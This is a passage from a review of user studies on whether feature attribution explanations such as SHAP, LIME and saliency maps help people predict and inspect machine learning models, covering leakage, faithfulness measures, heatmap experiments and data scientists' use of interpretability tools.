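Signed scores helped a great deal while people could see them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that practice with either kind of score still helped after the scores were removed, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who had practised with scores did 5 to 11 points better on incomes and wines than those who never saw any, but there was no real gain on forest cover. Only one of the six pairwise differences in the paper's appendix is statistically significant, the one for importance scores on wines.

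Asking people about every answer would have taken too long, so the researchers inferred their strategies by finding which version of the memory model best fitted each session's answers. When people could see signed scores, summing was always the best fit. Once the scores were removed, summing was the best fit for only 32% to 65% of sessions, depending on the dataset, and fixed features fitted the rest best. Many people had apparently been adding up the scores without learning which way each feature pushed the prediction, so they couldn't keep summing once the scores were gone.

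People shown importance scores again used a mixture of strategies. Summing fitted 37% to 39% of sessions, fixed features 22% to 35%, salient features 18% to 37%, and bar patterns 3% to 7%. Summing was the most accurate strategy, and significantly more accurate than fixed features on all three datasets. Salient features generally came second, but did poorly on the wine dataset. These figures leave out the 14% of participants whose answers looked most like random guessing. The researchers suggest that importance scores lead to less consistent reasoning because they don't show what counts against a prediction.

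The credibility of the inferred strategies depends on how well the memory model describes people. On average, it gave people's actual answers a higher probability than three general-purpose machine learning models did. But two of those three did better for people with signed scores on a measure that also penalises adjustable parameters. The memory model also reproduced average accuracy on the income data almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), but the researchers had fitted it to the same participants. The think-aloud study's evidence that the strategies exist is stronger than the online study's evidence of exactly how common they are.

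### When the scores give the answer away

In the forest cover task, people who could see signed scores predicted the model's output correctly 95% of the time. Without the scores, the same people were right 57% of the time, about as often as people who had never seen any. They had learned almost nothing about the model that they could use without the scores.

Anyone who sees the SHAP scores and the base value can add them up to get the prediction, as in the income example. This problem is called leakage. A person could do this for a thousand cases with the feature names hidden, without learning that the model uses education.

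Hiding the base value doesn't solve the problem. In the income example, a reader who adds only the bars gets +1.3 and wrongly answers "yes". With a base value of −1.5, adding the bars gives the wrong answer whenever the scores sum to between 0 and +1.5, and the right answer otherwise. If readers add the bars, their test results therefore depend on which cases they are shown and have little to do with understanding.

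LIME scores also reveal the model's prediction, though less exactly, because LIME only approximates the model. That may be one reason accuracy with signed scores was highest for forest cover, the only one of the three datasets explained with SHAP. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran their memory model as a set of virtual readers. With signed scores, these readers did as well after one practice case as after 13, since adding up the bars takes no experience with the model being explained.

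A test should hide the scores, because real users need to predict what the model will do on cases that come without an explanation. When users do have the scores in front of them, they can usually see the prediction as well, so they gain nothing from being able to recalculate it.

Researchers have two main ways to test whether feature attributions help people predict a model's output. They can show the attributions during practice and withhold them during the test, or they can show them for one case and ask people to predict the output for a changed version of that case.

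### Students predicting films and incomes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both ways of avoiding leakage. Their LIME display made the need obvious, since it included the model's predicted output. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted high incomes from census data. The forward test had four stages:

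1. Students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again, without looking back.

In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicted its output for an altered version. They did this again with an explanation of the original case. The alteration changed the model's answer half of the time. In the forward test, the model was wrong on half of the cases, so students who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%.

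Across both tests, LIME raised people's accuracy in predicting the model's output on income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), from an average baseline of 71%. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The study also tested four other kinds of explanation, including simple rules and a combination of several methods. Of these, only explanations that compared a case with a typical example produced a clear gain, which was 9.5 points in the counterfactual test.

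These two gains come from 20 comparisons in the main results, and one in 20 would reach significance by chance. With only 39 sessions spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, the study could also have missed moderate benefits. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but by then students had also studied the examples a second time. This second look can't have helped much, since most of the other methods produced little or no improvement.

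One of their cases shows how LIME can fail on a changed input. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", the model rated it as negative. LIME had given each of its five chosen words a weight below 0.04, on top of a baseline of 0.91, so students had no reason to expect from those weights that changing three of the words would reverse the prediction. Across students with all kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

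Asking people to predict how the model will respond to a changed input avoids leakage, but the scores often don't contain the answer. The three invented income models, for example, had identical bar charts but responded differently to more education. A reader who fails such a question may still have understood the chart.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did", but these ratings did not reliably predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

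### Editing hotel reviews

By the time of the test, some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) made this easier in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* by giving people a test case after every two practice cases. They also let people experiment with the model and gave them a task that requires less than a full prediction.

The models detected fake hotel reviews from the dataset behind the "Chicago" example. People are right about 60% of the time on this task and the models almost 90%, so participants could not do well by relying on what they already knew. For each review, they guessed the model's answer and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its answer. They could reword the review, such as by replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but could not change the experience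 it described, such as by inventing rude staff. The model's confidence updated as they typed.

Some participants also saw highlighted words during practice, but nobody saw them at test. The 173 participants each worked on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews and made 7.5 edits per review on average, so a typical participant saw the model respond to about 225 different texts. The two models were BERT and a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. The table's column for guesses covers both phases, since participants always guessed before seeing any highlights. The other two columns cover only the test reviews.

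| Model and explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Predictions reversed by editing | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT, weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
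| BERT, the same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which stayed only a little above chance. This was true even for the linear model, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret. Predicting its output means weighing every word of a review at once, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people could predict a linear model's output when it used two features but not when it used eight.

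The editing task showed much clearer differences between the explanations. During practice, people who saw integrated gradients highlights reversed 23.6% of BERT's predictions, compared with 15.0% for people without highlights. This advantage almost vanished at test, once the highlights were gone. LIME didn't help in either phase. Participants did pay attention to the highlights, because well over a fifth of their edits were to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. But they seem to have used the highlights only to decide what to edit in the review in front of them.

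Only the cue words gave a large and statistically clear benefit during the test. To find them, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, then took the 20 words it most strongly associated with each answer. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88% of these reviews. Its word weights alone may have helped, but the difference could be due to chance.

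A list of cue words stays the same from one review to the next, so people can learn it, whereas LIME's scores describe one review at a time and leave readers to find the general pattern. About a fifth of the edits at test involved a cue word, even though the list was no longer on the screen. This favours global explanations, at least for this purpose. But knowing 40 useful words didn't help people guess BERT's answer, so they had learned some of what affects its predictions and not how it weighs everything together.

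### SHAP in schools and housing

Undergraduates and online workers may have little reason to care about wines or hotel reviews. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited 168 people who worked in school education and 168 who worked in real estate, and gave each group a task from public policy. The education group predicted whether a model would classify a student as likely to fail, and the real estate group predicted whether a model would value a house at $645,000 or more.

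Each participant used one interpretable model, either a small decision tree or a linear formula, and one random forest, which is too complex to read. About half of the forests came with SHAP scores. All four displays showed which features mattered most overall. For each model, participants predicted one output and then named the feature most important to the model as a whole.

SHAP's effect on the predictions differed between the two groups. Among the education workers, people with the random forest did better without SHAP scores than with them, though neither version of the forest differed significantly from the decision tree. SHAP seems to have helped the real estate workers: those without it predicted the forest significantly worse than others predicted the tree, while those with it did about as well as people with the tree. Both results are weak evidence because they rest on a single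 prediction per model.

People were better at naming the most important feature when they had SHAP scores. In the housing task, 75 of 88 people with the scores chose the right feature, compared with 45 of 72 without them. In the education task, 87 of 91 chose correctly with the scores and 60 of 69 without them. The feature with the largest SHAP score was nearly always the most important one overall, so the display usually showed the answer. People did worst with the decision tree in both tasks, often because they picked the feature at the top of the diagram.

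Bell and colleagues think that extra information confused people. About a third of the time, participants reported being confused, and in the education task those who reported confusion were worse at predicting the output. The exception was people who saw the forest without SHAP scores. They predicted well even when confused, but there were only 14 of them. The study can't show that the extra information caused the confusion, because people who found the task difficult for other reasons would also have said they were confused. Bin Rawshan and colleagues criticise "confusion" as too loose an explanation, and their own participants suggest a more specific one, that people who can't make sense of the scores fall back on a few favourite features.

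### Language models as stand-in readers

Studies like these are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the human participants with language models. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how two smaller language models would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. For each new question, they gave GPT-4 the ten most similar earlier questions, with the smaller model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation of each answer. They gave it no explanation for the new question, since that could have revealed the answer.

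Two of the four explanation methods, integrated gradients and attention, were feature attributions. Attention scores words by how much weight the network gives them in its last layer. GPT-4 received these attributions as lists of the 25 highest-scoring pieces of text. None of the four methods reliably improved its predictions. The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 0.09 for predicting 60% when the true probability is 80%. The average error without explanations was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 with integrated gradients.

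GPT-4 could use explanations when they were informative. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model with a known formula and wrote explanations of it by hand. A rough description reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. An inability to use explanations therefore doesn't fully account for the failure with real attributions, although a list of high-scoring words is a much poorer explanation than a formula.

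The researchers also gave 375 of the questions to ten people, who worked for 40 hours each. As with GPT-4, no method clearly helped them overall. But on hiring decisions, two kinds of explanation helped the people and not GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than the people on almost every topic. A stand-in that already predicts well from the examples has less to gain from an explanation, so testing explanations on it may miss benefits that a person would get.

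*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict a model's output without using the explanations. *ConSim* (2025) treats its simulated users as an approximation that is easier to run than a study with people, and that can justify such a study but not replace it.

According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), De Bona and colleagues were the first to show that language models standing in for participants could reproduce the conclusions of a user study on explanations, but they covered only one study in one domain. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* compares 14 models with the human results of five studies and examines how their agreement with people varies by model and task.

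A language model may rank explanations as people do but use them differently. GPT-4 could see all ten examples when it made each prediction, while Hase and Bansal's students had to remember theirs. The bypassing that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes would also make an explanation look useless for a reason unrelated to human readers. The virtual readers built by Bin Rawshan and colleagues forget, as people do, but can use only the strategies they were given. The researchers recommend them for forming hypotheses, and *ConSim* gives simulated users much the same role, with studies of real people to follow.

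## Whether more faithful attributions are better understood

Developers usually rank attribution methods by computed measures of faithfulness, and many assume that the method with the best scores will also help people most. *ConEx* (2026), for example, introduces a method for images that beats eight others on such measures. It also reports better results on tests of how understandable the maps are, and takes this as evidence that faithfulness makes explanations easier to understand. But a method can have both qualities without either causing the other. To find out whether faithfulness helps, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the explanation the same.

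### How developers compute faithfulness

The most common measures of faithfulness test how the prediction changes when features are removed. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes one called the deletion measure. Software blacks out the pixels of an image, from the highest score to the lowest, and reruns the model repeatedly along the way. If the scores are faithful, the probability of the original answer should fall quickly.

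The result is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the software removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which gives an area of 0.21. With another it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which gives 0.54, so the first map counts as more faithful. The insertion measure instead starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher is better.

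Two similar measures for text can disagree about the same explanation. *Sufficiency* is how far the probability falls when the model sees only the marked words, and *comprehensiveness* is how far it falls when the model sees everything else. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives the review "Superb and never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two explanations each mark one word:

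| Marked word | Probability with only that word | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| never | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

"Superb" alone is enough for a positive answer, but the model still gives one when the word is deleted. "Never" is useless alone, but deleting it leaves "Superb and dull". Sufficiency therefore favours the explanation that highlights "superb", and comprehensiveness favours the one that highlights "never". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals are possible and conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral. What replaces a deleted feature also matters. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note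 that a measure favours attribution methods that use the same replacement in their calculations.

Other measures, including Bang and colleagues', use a map's overlap with a region that is supposed to matter. If that region is a box around the object in a photograph, a map can score well even when the model relied on the background. Overlap is a better measure of faithfulness when researchers know which region the model based its answer on, and knowing this generally requires artificial data.

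### Heatmaps that miss by a known amount

Baer and colleagues designed their study of curves to test whether faithfulness affects understanding. Each curve had 200 time points and combined a randomly wandering line with a peak or a valley 30 points wide. The imaginary AI answered "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. Because the wandering line had other peaks and valleys, people needed the heatmap to find the one that determined the answer. The researchers assigned the AI's answers instead of training a model, so they knew exactly which part of the curve determined each answer.

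The researchers divided the 200 participants into four groups. One group's heatmaps covered the whole decisive stretch. For the other groups, the researchers moved the heatmap left or right at random by about 5, 9 or 14 time points, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch. They also added noise and smoothing to make the heatmaps look like real attributions. The heatmaps had the same colours and general appearance in every group and differed only in position.

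After 20 practice curves, everyone predicted the AI's answers for 20 test curves, with the heatmaps still visible.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | People | Mean accuracy at test | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

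Faithfulness clearly affected accuracy, which was 14.6 percentage points lower with 70% overlap than with full overlap (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). Guessing would have given 50%. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% lowered accuracy by only another 1.9 points. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points, or two answers in 20, which was the smallest difference they considered meaningful.

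The result for the drop from 100% to 85% faithfulness is inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the study can't show whether a small loss of faithfulness does harm. This is unfortunate for developers, because Baer and colleagues think that competing methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

The heatmaps had lost almost all their value by 70% overlap, but it is unclear whether they lost it suddenly or gradually. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further loss of overlap hardly matters. People who guess are right half of the time, though, so average accuracy had little room to fall once it reached 54%. A steady decline that levelled off near 50% would look much the same, and the first two drops were similar in size (6.6 and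 8.1 points).

### Who learned the rule

The averages describe few of the participants well. Of the 51 people shown fully faithful heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. They had clearly learned something, since guessing would produce a score that high only about once in 170 attempts. Many of the other 28 stayed near 50%. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

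A heatmap covering 70% of a peak was nearly useless, possibly because the shifts went in both directions. A heatmap too far to the left of a peak shows more of the rise than of the fall, and so does one too far to the right of a valley. A rising line under the heatmap could therefore mean either class, and someone who took it as a sign of Class A would be right about half the time. Baer and colleagues mention that the misplaced heatmaps partly highlighted trends. In the two lowest groups, 70 of 98 people named a wrong feature, and some of them may have accurately described what their heatmap showed.

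Even with fully faithful heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people named the peaks and valleys. The heatmaps showed people where to look but did not show what to look for there. Six of the 51 wrote only about the highlighting, not the curve beneath it, so they may not have understood what the display was for.

Slightly more people named the rule in the group with 85% overlap than in the fully faithful group (17 compared with 14), but they were less able to use it. Only 8 of the 17 scored 16 or more, compared with 12 of the 14. Perhaps they knew that peaks and valleys mattered but couldn't always tell which one the heatmap was highlighting.

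People with poor heatmaps often didn't realise that they had learned little. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap and 59% in the fully faithful group. The study had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a misplaced heatmap merely fails to help or draws attention away from the right place.

### Comparing real methods on photographs

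Earlier studies comparing real attribution methods mostly found a weak link, or none, between a method's computed scores and how much it helped people. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* concludes that automated measures typically diverge from the results of user studies. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which studied a different kind of explanation, also found generally weak correlations between computed measures and people's ratings.

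Of the image studies, the one by Colin and colleagues came closest to measuring understanding of the model. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some saw saliency maps during practice, but nobody saw them during the test. Participants could look back at the practice images, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

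Participants had to predict how a model told huskies from wolves, one family of leaves from another, and kit foxes from red foxes. The husky model relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of people who practised without maps, so 1.34 means 34% higher accuracy. The maps in the last row marked eye-catching parts of the photograph and did not depend on the model.

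| Map shown during practice | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

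Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped participants significantly with huskies and wolves, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients with leaves. No method helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues computed faithfulness by deletion and found that it had at best a weak relation to these results, and possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

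The similarity of the highlighted regions explained the results better. The more alike the regions were for the two classes, the less the maps helped. A reader who sees snow marked behind a wolf and grass behind a husky can tell what the model uses, but a map that marks the ears on foxes of both classes doesn't show which property of the ears matters. A perfectly faithful map would have the same limitation, because it also shows only which regions the model uses.

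But the methods differed in how their maps looked as well as in faithfulness, and some maps were much more complicated than others. On the husky task, the simplest maps, measured by compressed file size, were the most useful. If the more faithful methods happen to produce maps that are harder to read, that difficulty could cancel out any benefit of faithfulness. With only six methods in each task, the study couldn't separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of complexity.

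### Judging whether an AI is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested overlap measures on a different task. They showed 320 lay people photographs with an AI's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw a heatmap. On photographs of everyday objects, the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and a box around the object correlated with people's accuracy at only 0.15 to 0.22. For another method, and for photographs of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

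This is weak evidence about understanding, because people can often check a label by looking at the photograph. Many of them answered correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped with the object. Nguyen and colleagues also tried heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the AI. On everyday photographs, including some that the researchers had altered to make the AI mislabel them, people were right 72.1% of the time with these maps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no map.

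The correlations also came only from photographs that the AI had labelled correctly, so anyone who accepted its labels would have been right every time, however good or bad the map was.

Kares and colleagues asked about the model more directly. They showed 166 graduates in information technology three photographs from each of 12 classes, with maps from one of three methods. For each class, participants estimated how often the model was right and judged which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

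Guided Backpropagation, whose maps look like outlines of objects, scored best on four of seven computed measures, including deletion. But people did best with Grad-CAM. Their estimates were off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They misjudged 37% of the further photographs with Grad-CAM and about 40% with the other two, so they did not do much better than chance with any method.

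Grad-CAM had an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. Its maps lay on top of a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph behind LIME's maps was faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had none. Kares and colleagues showed the original photograph above every map, but people who saw LIME or Guided Backpropagation maps still had to combine the two images in their heads.

They also compared maps made by the same method, which avoids this problem. Better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with less accurate estimates for LIME, although both scores are supposed to measure faithfulness. These links are weak evidence in either direction, because each rests on just 12 classes and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not for differences in how hard the classes were to judge.

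### Recognising the object instead of the model's reasons

Some tests of understanding include no questions about the model. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) presents a method that scores whole shapes in an image instead of pixels. In its user study, 43 people saw photographs with everything hidden except the highest-scoring area and were asked "What is this object?", with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. The visible area was the same size for all four methods compared.

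Prabhakaran and colleagues asked participants to name the object in a partly visible photograph, regardless of the model's answer. Participants were correct 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods based on Shapley values. The researchers call this task forward simulation, but a high score shows that the visible part of the photograph was recognisable.

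Such a test can even favour an unfaithful map. The husky model relied on snow, so a faithful map would leave only snow visible, and few people could tell from that which animal was in the picture. A map that wrongly marked the animal's face would let nearly everyone answer correctly, but it would hide the model's fault.

The study's own results also give no sign that people recognise more objects with more faithful methods. Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion score of the four methods on the same collection of photographs, yet people recognised the most objects with it. Participants preferred MorphoSHAP's maps in 60.1% of trials, but they chose after seeing the photograph and its correct label, so their preferences also measured how well a map fitted the object.

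An earlier study had the same problem. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people masked photographs of faces and asked whether the expression was happy or angry. People did consistently best with Guided Backpropagation, while a computed measure based on the same masks produced no stable ranking of the methods. Biessmann and Refiano concluded that computed measures don't represent what matters to people. But a mask that preserves outlines makes an expression easier to recognize whether or not the model uses outlines.

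### How far the curve study generalises

Baer and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of the effect of faithfulness itself than these comparisons do, because it changed only the position of the heatmap and participants had no outside knowledge to rely on. Its general findings are also plausible in other settings. People who must learn an unfamiliar rule from an explanation will struggle if it highlights the wrong place, and they may not find the rule even when it highlights the right one.

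The percentages are much less likely to carry over. An overlap of 70% can't be converted into a deletion score, and nobody knows where current methods would fall on Baer and colleagues' scale. The harm from a misplaced heatmap also depends on the material. If a heatmap on a photograph covers most of a dog's head and some of the grass beside it, a viewer can guess that the head was meant. Viewers can't make a similar correction on an abstract curve. In a table of data, each score already belongs to a named feature, so an error would be a bar of the wrong length or direction, which the study didn't test.

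Real methods may also make different kinds of errors. The heatmaps in the study missed to the left or right at random, so people couldn't learn to compensate. They might learn to if a method always marked a stretch slightly too late. But real models usually follow more complicated rules than "peak or valley", which could make even faithful attributions harder to learn from. Participants typically finished in about 12 minutes, and someone who works with a model for weeks might learn more from the same heatmaps.

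The imaginary AI was also always right, so a heatmap that was faithful to the AI also marked what truly separated the two classes. A real model can rely on features that don't truly separate them. A faithful map of the husky model marks the snow, which shows what the model used but not what makes an animal a wolf. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to find out whether people notice a flawed rule when the explanation shows it accurately.

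## How data scientists inspect models with attributions

Data scientists use attributions partly to find faults before a model goes into use. Many faults start in the training data, for example when someone fills in missing values badly or records the same information twice. At best, an attribution shows an odd pattern, and the data scientist still has to notice it, question it and trace it back to the data.

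Kaur and colleagues studied how well data scientists can inspect models with two widely used packages, SHAP and InterpretML's version of the GAM. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced, watched 11 practitioners inspect a model, and then surveyed 197 people.

### Problems hidden in census data

The researchers identified six common problems from the interviews and worked each one into the census income data or into a question about it. The 11 practitioners, all from one large technology company, each received a notebook (a document that combines code with its results) containing the data, a trained model and charts from one of the packages. Six people had a GAM and five had SHAP. They explored the notebook freely and then answered ten questions, six of them about the problems.

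| Problem | How it appeared | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | One job category split into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours given only as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 or 90+ | 3 of 11 |
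| Outdated data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model from explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The false ages distorted the model's predictions because only high earners received them. In an invented example, 25 people in a dataset are really 38, and nine of them are high earners. Giving 25 other high earners the age of 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 9 in 25 (36%) to 34 in 50 (68%). The model then learns that being 38 is a strong sign of a high income, and the plot for age shows a spike there. Its predictions for people who really are 38 would be too high.

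Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, mostly the last two in the table. Those two took little investigation, since one question asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The other four problems were in the data, and the 11 participants made 11 of a possible 44 finds there. The scoring was also generous, because any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as a find.

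The participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Some explained the spike away. One GAM user wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!" But the comparison used the same altered ages as the model, so the two were bound to match.

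Several participants also trusted the packages because they were public and popular, without fully understanding them. Two others, by contrast, made little use of the charts. One of them couldn't judge the sizes of the contributions in SHAP's force plot by eye.

The inquiry had a small sample of eleven people from one company. All of them had a package to use, so the inquiry can't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems with their ordinary methods.

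### A survey with scrambled charts

The survey used the same data, models and packages, but respondents saw fixed charts and the results of common commands instead of a working notebook. Kaur and colleagues kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied text. The respondents were in four groups of 46 to 51 people. Two groups saw GAM charts and two saw SHAP charts. In each pair, one group saw the real charts, and the other saw global and local charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared most important.

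Respondents answered four questions with right answers, such as which feature ranked third in the chart. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them and reported a lower mental workload. All three differences were statistically significant with both real and scrambled charts. Scrambling the charts didn't affect accuracy, confidence or workload, which makes sense because the third-longest bar is equally easy to find whatever its label.

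The researchers also asked people to write what the score axis represented. An answer counted as "accurate" if it explained the values, "partly accurate" if it was right but incomplete, and "superficial" if it only repeated the axis title, such as "SHAP value".

| Description of the score axis | Local chart | Plot for one feature | Global chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
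| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Superficial | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The top row probably overstates respondents' ignorance, since the survey took 44 minutes on average and someone who types "SHAP value" into a box may just be tired. The bottom row is harder to excuse, because people in it often wrote, wrongly, that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. Many respondents also thought the packages could do things they can't, such as automatically check a dataset for social bias.

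Most people were still willing to deploy the model. On a seven-point scale of readiness for deployment, 18.3% gave a low rating and 14.2% a neutral one, so about two thirds were favourable. A favourable rating was defensible, since both models were right on about 90% of test cases. But many respondents gave intuition as their reason, and some invented explanations for what the charts showed. One said the model "correctly" treated widowed people as likely to earn more, because they inherit assets. Another, who saw scrambled SHAP charts, said a high income made "actual sense" for someone with a college education, a full-time job and a civilian spouse.

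However, respondents who saw scrambled charts were clearly less confident that the model was reasonable, and this effect was stronger among GAM users. So people did look at what the charts contained and were not reassured just by having them. But scrambling made no significant difference to deployment ratings or to how many people voiced a suspicion about the data, the model or the package.

As with any implausible attribution, respondents couldn't tell from the chart alone whether the model or the explanation was at fault.

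People who felt sure that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. This link is much stronger than the one Baer and colleagues found between participants' self-ratings and their success in predicting an AI, probably because people can more easily check whether they can pick out the third-longest bar than whether they can predict a model.

SHAP was too slow to run on the GAM, so the researchers used it to explain a different model, built with LightGBM, a package that combines many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904), but the LightGBM model could include interactions between features, which make SHAP's plots messier than a GAM's curves. The study supports using InterpretML's GAM over SHAP with LightGBM for a task like this one, but the model, the method and the design of the charts all differed, so we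 can't tell which of them gave the GAM its advantage.

### The same faults at a bank

Baghele's (2021) master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, partly repeated the earlier study, with less discouraging results about what data scientists notice. Baghele watched ten data scientists at ING, a Dutch bank, inspect a model that predicted whether people would repay a home equity loan. Half had SHAP and half had a GAM. The data contained most of the same problems as in the earlier study, including a false spike, this time at an average credit history of 78 months.

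Nine of the 10 noticed the spike, compared with four of 11 in the original inquiry. They were no better at finding the duplicate categories, which one person noticed, or the redundant features, which two noticed. They were also much less willing to deploy the model, giving it an average of 2.85 out of 7.

Baghele saw few people accept the charts without question, but many noticed something odd and did not pursue it. One called the jump "interesting", asked why it happened, and then gave the top rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Another asked whether two features were the same, which they were, but then described each as if it had its own effect.

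Several things could explain the difference in deployment ratings. Participants complained that the model wasn't accurate enough, and bankers may be warier of a lending model than technology workers are of a census exercise. With ten people in one study and 11 in the other, much of the difference could also be due to chance. The problems that both groups missed are more informative. Redundant features are harder to spot than a spike, which anyone can see in the right plot, because the credit is split between them and each looks less important than it is. To find them, people have to compare two charts or read the column names.

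### Whether ready-made charts discourage effort

Neither inquiry had a group that worked without explanations. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They suspected that the way people ration their attention caused more of the trouble than the charts did. They drew on the theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people have limited time, information and mental capacity, and so *satisfice*, or settle for the first option that seems good enough. Someone inspecting a model may accept the first answer they see in a chart, much as someone ordering dinner through an app may choose a highly rated dish without reading the whole menu.

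The 119 participants all had experience of machine learning. They received the census data, again with the false ages and the two education columns, in one of five notebooks:

- One had no ready-made explanations. Participants could produce their own with code.
- Two had fixed charts, from a GAM or from SHAP.
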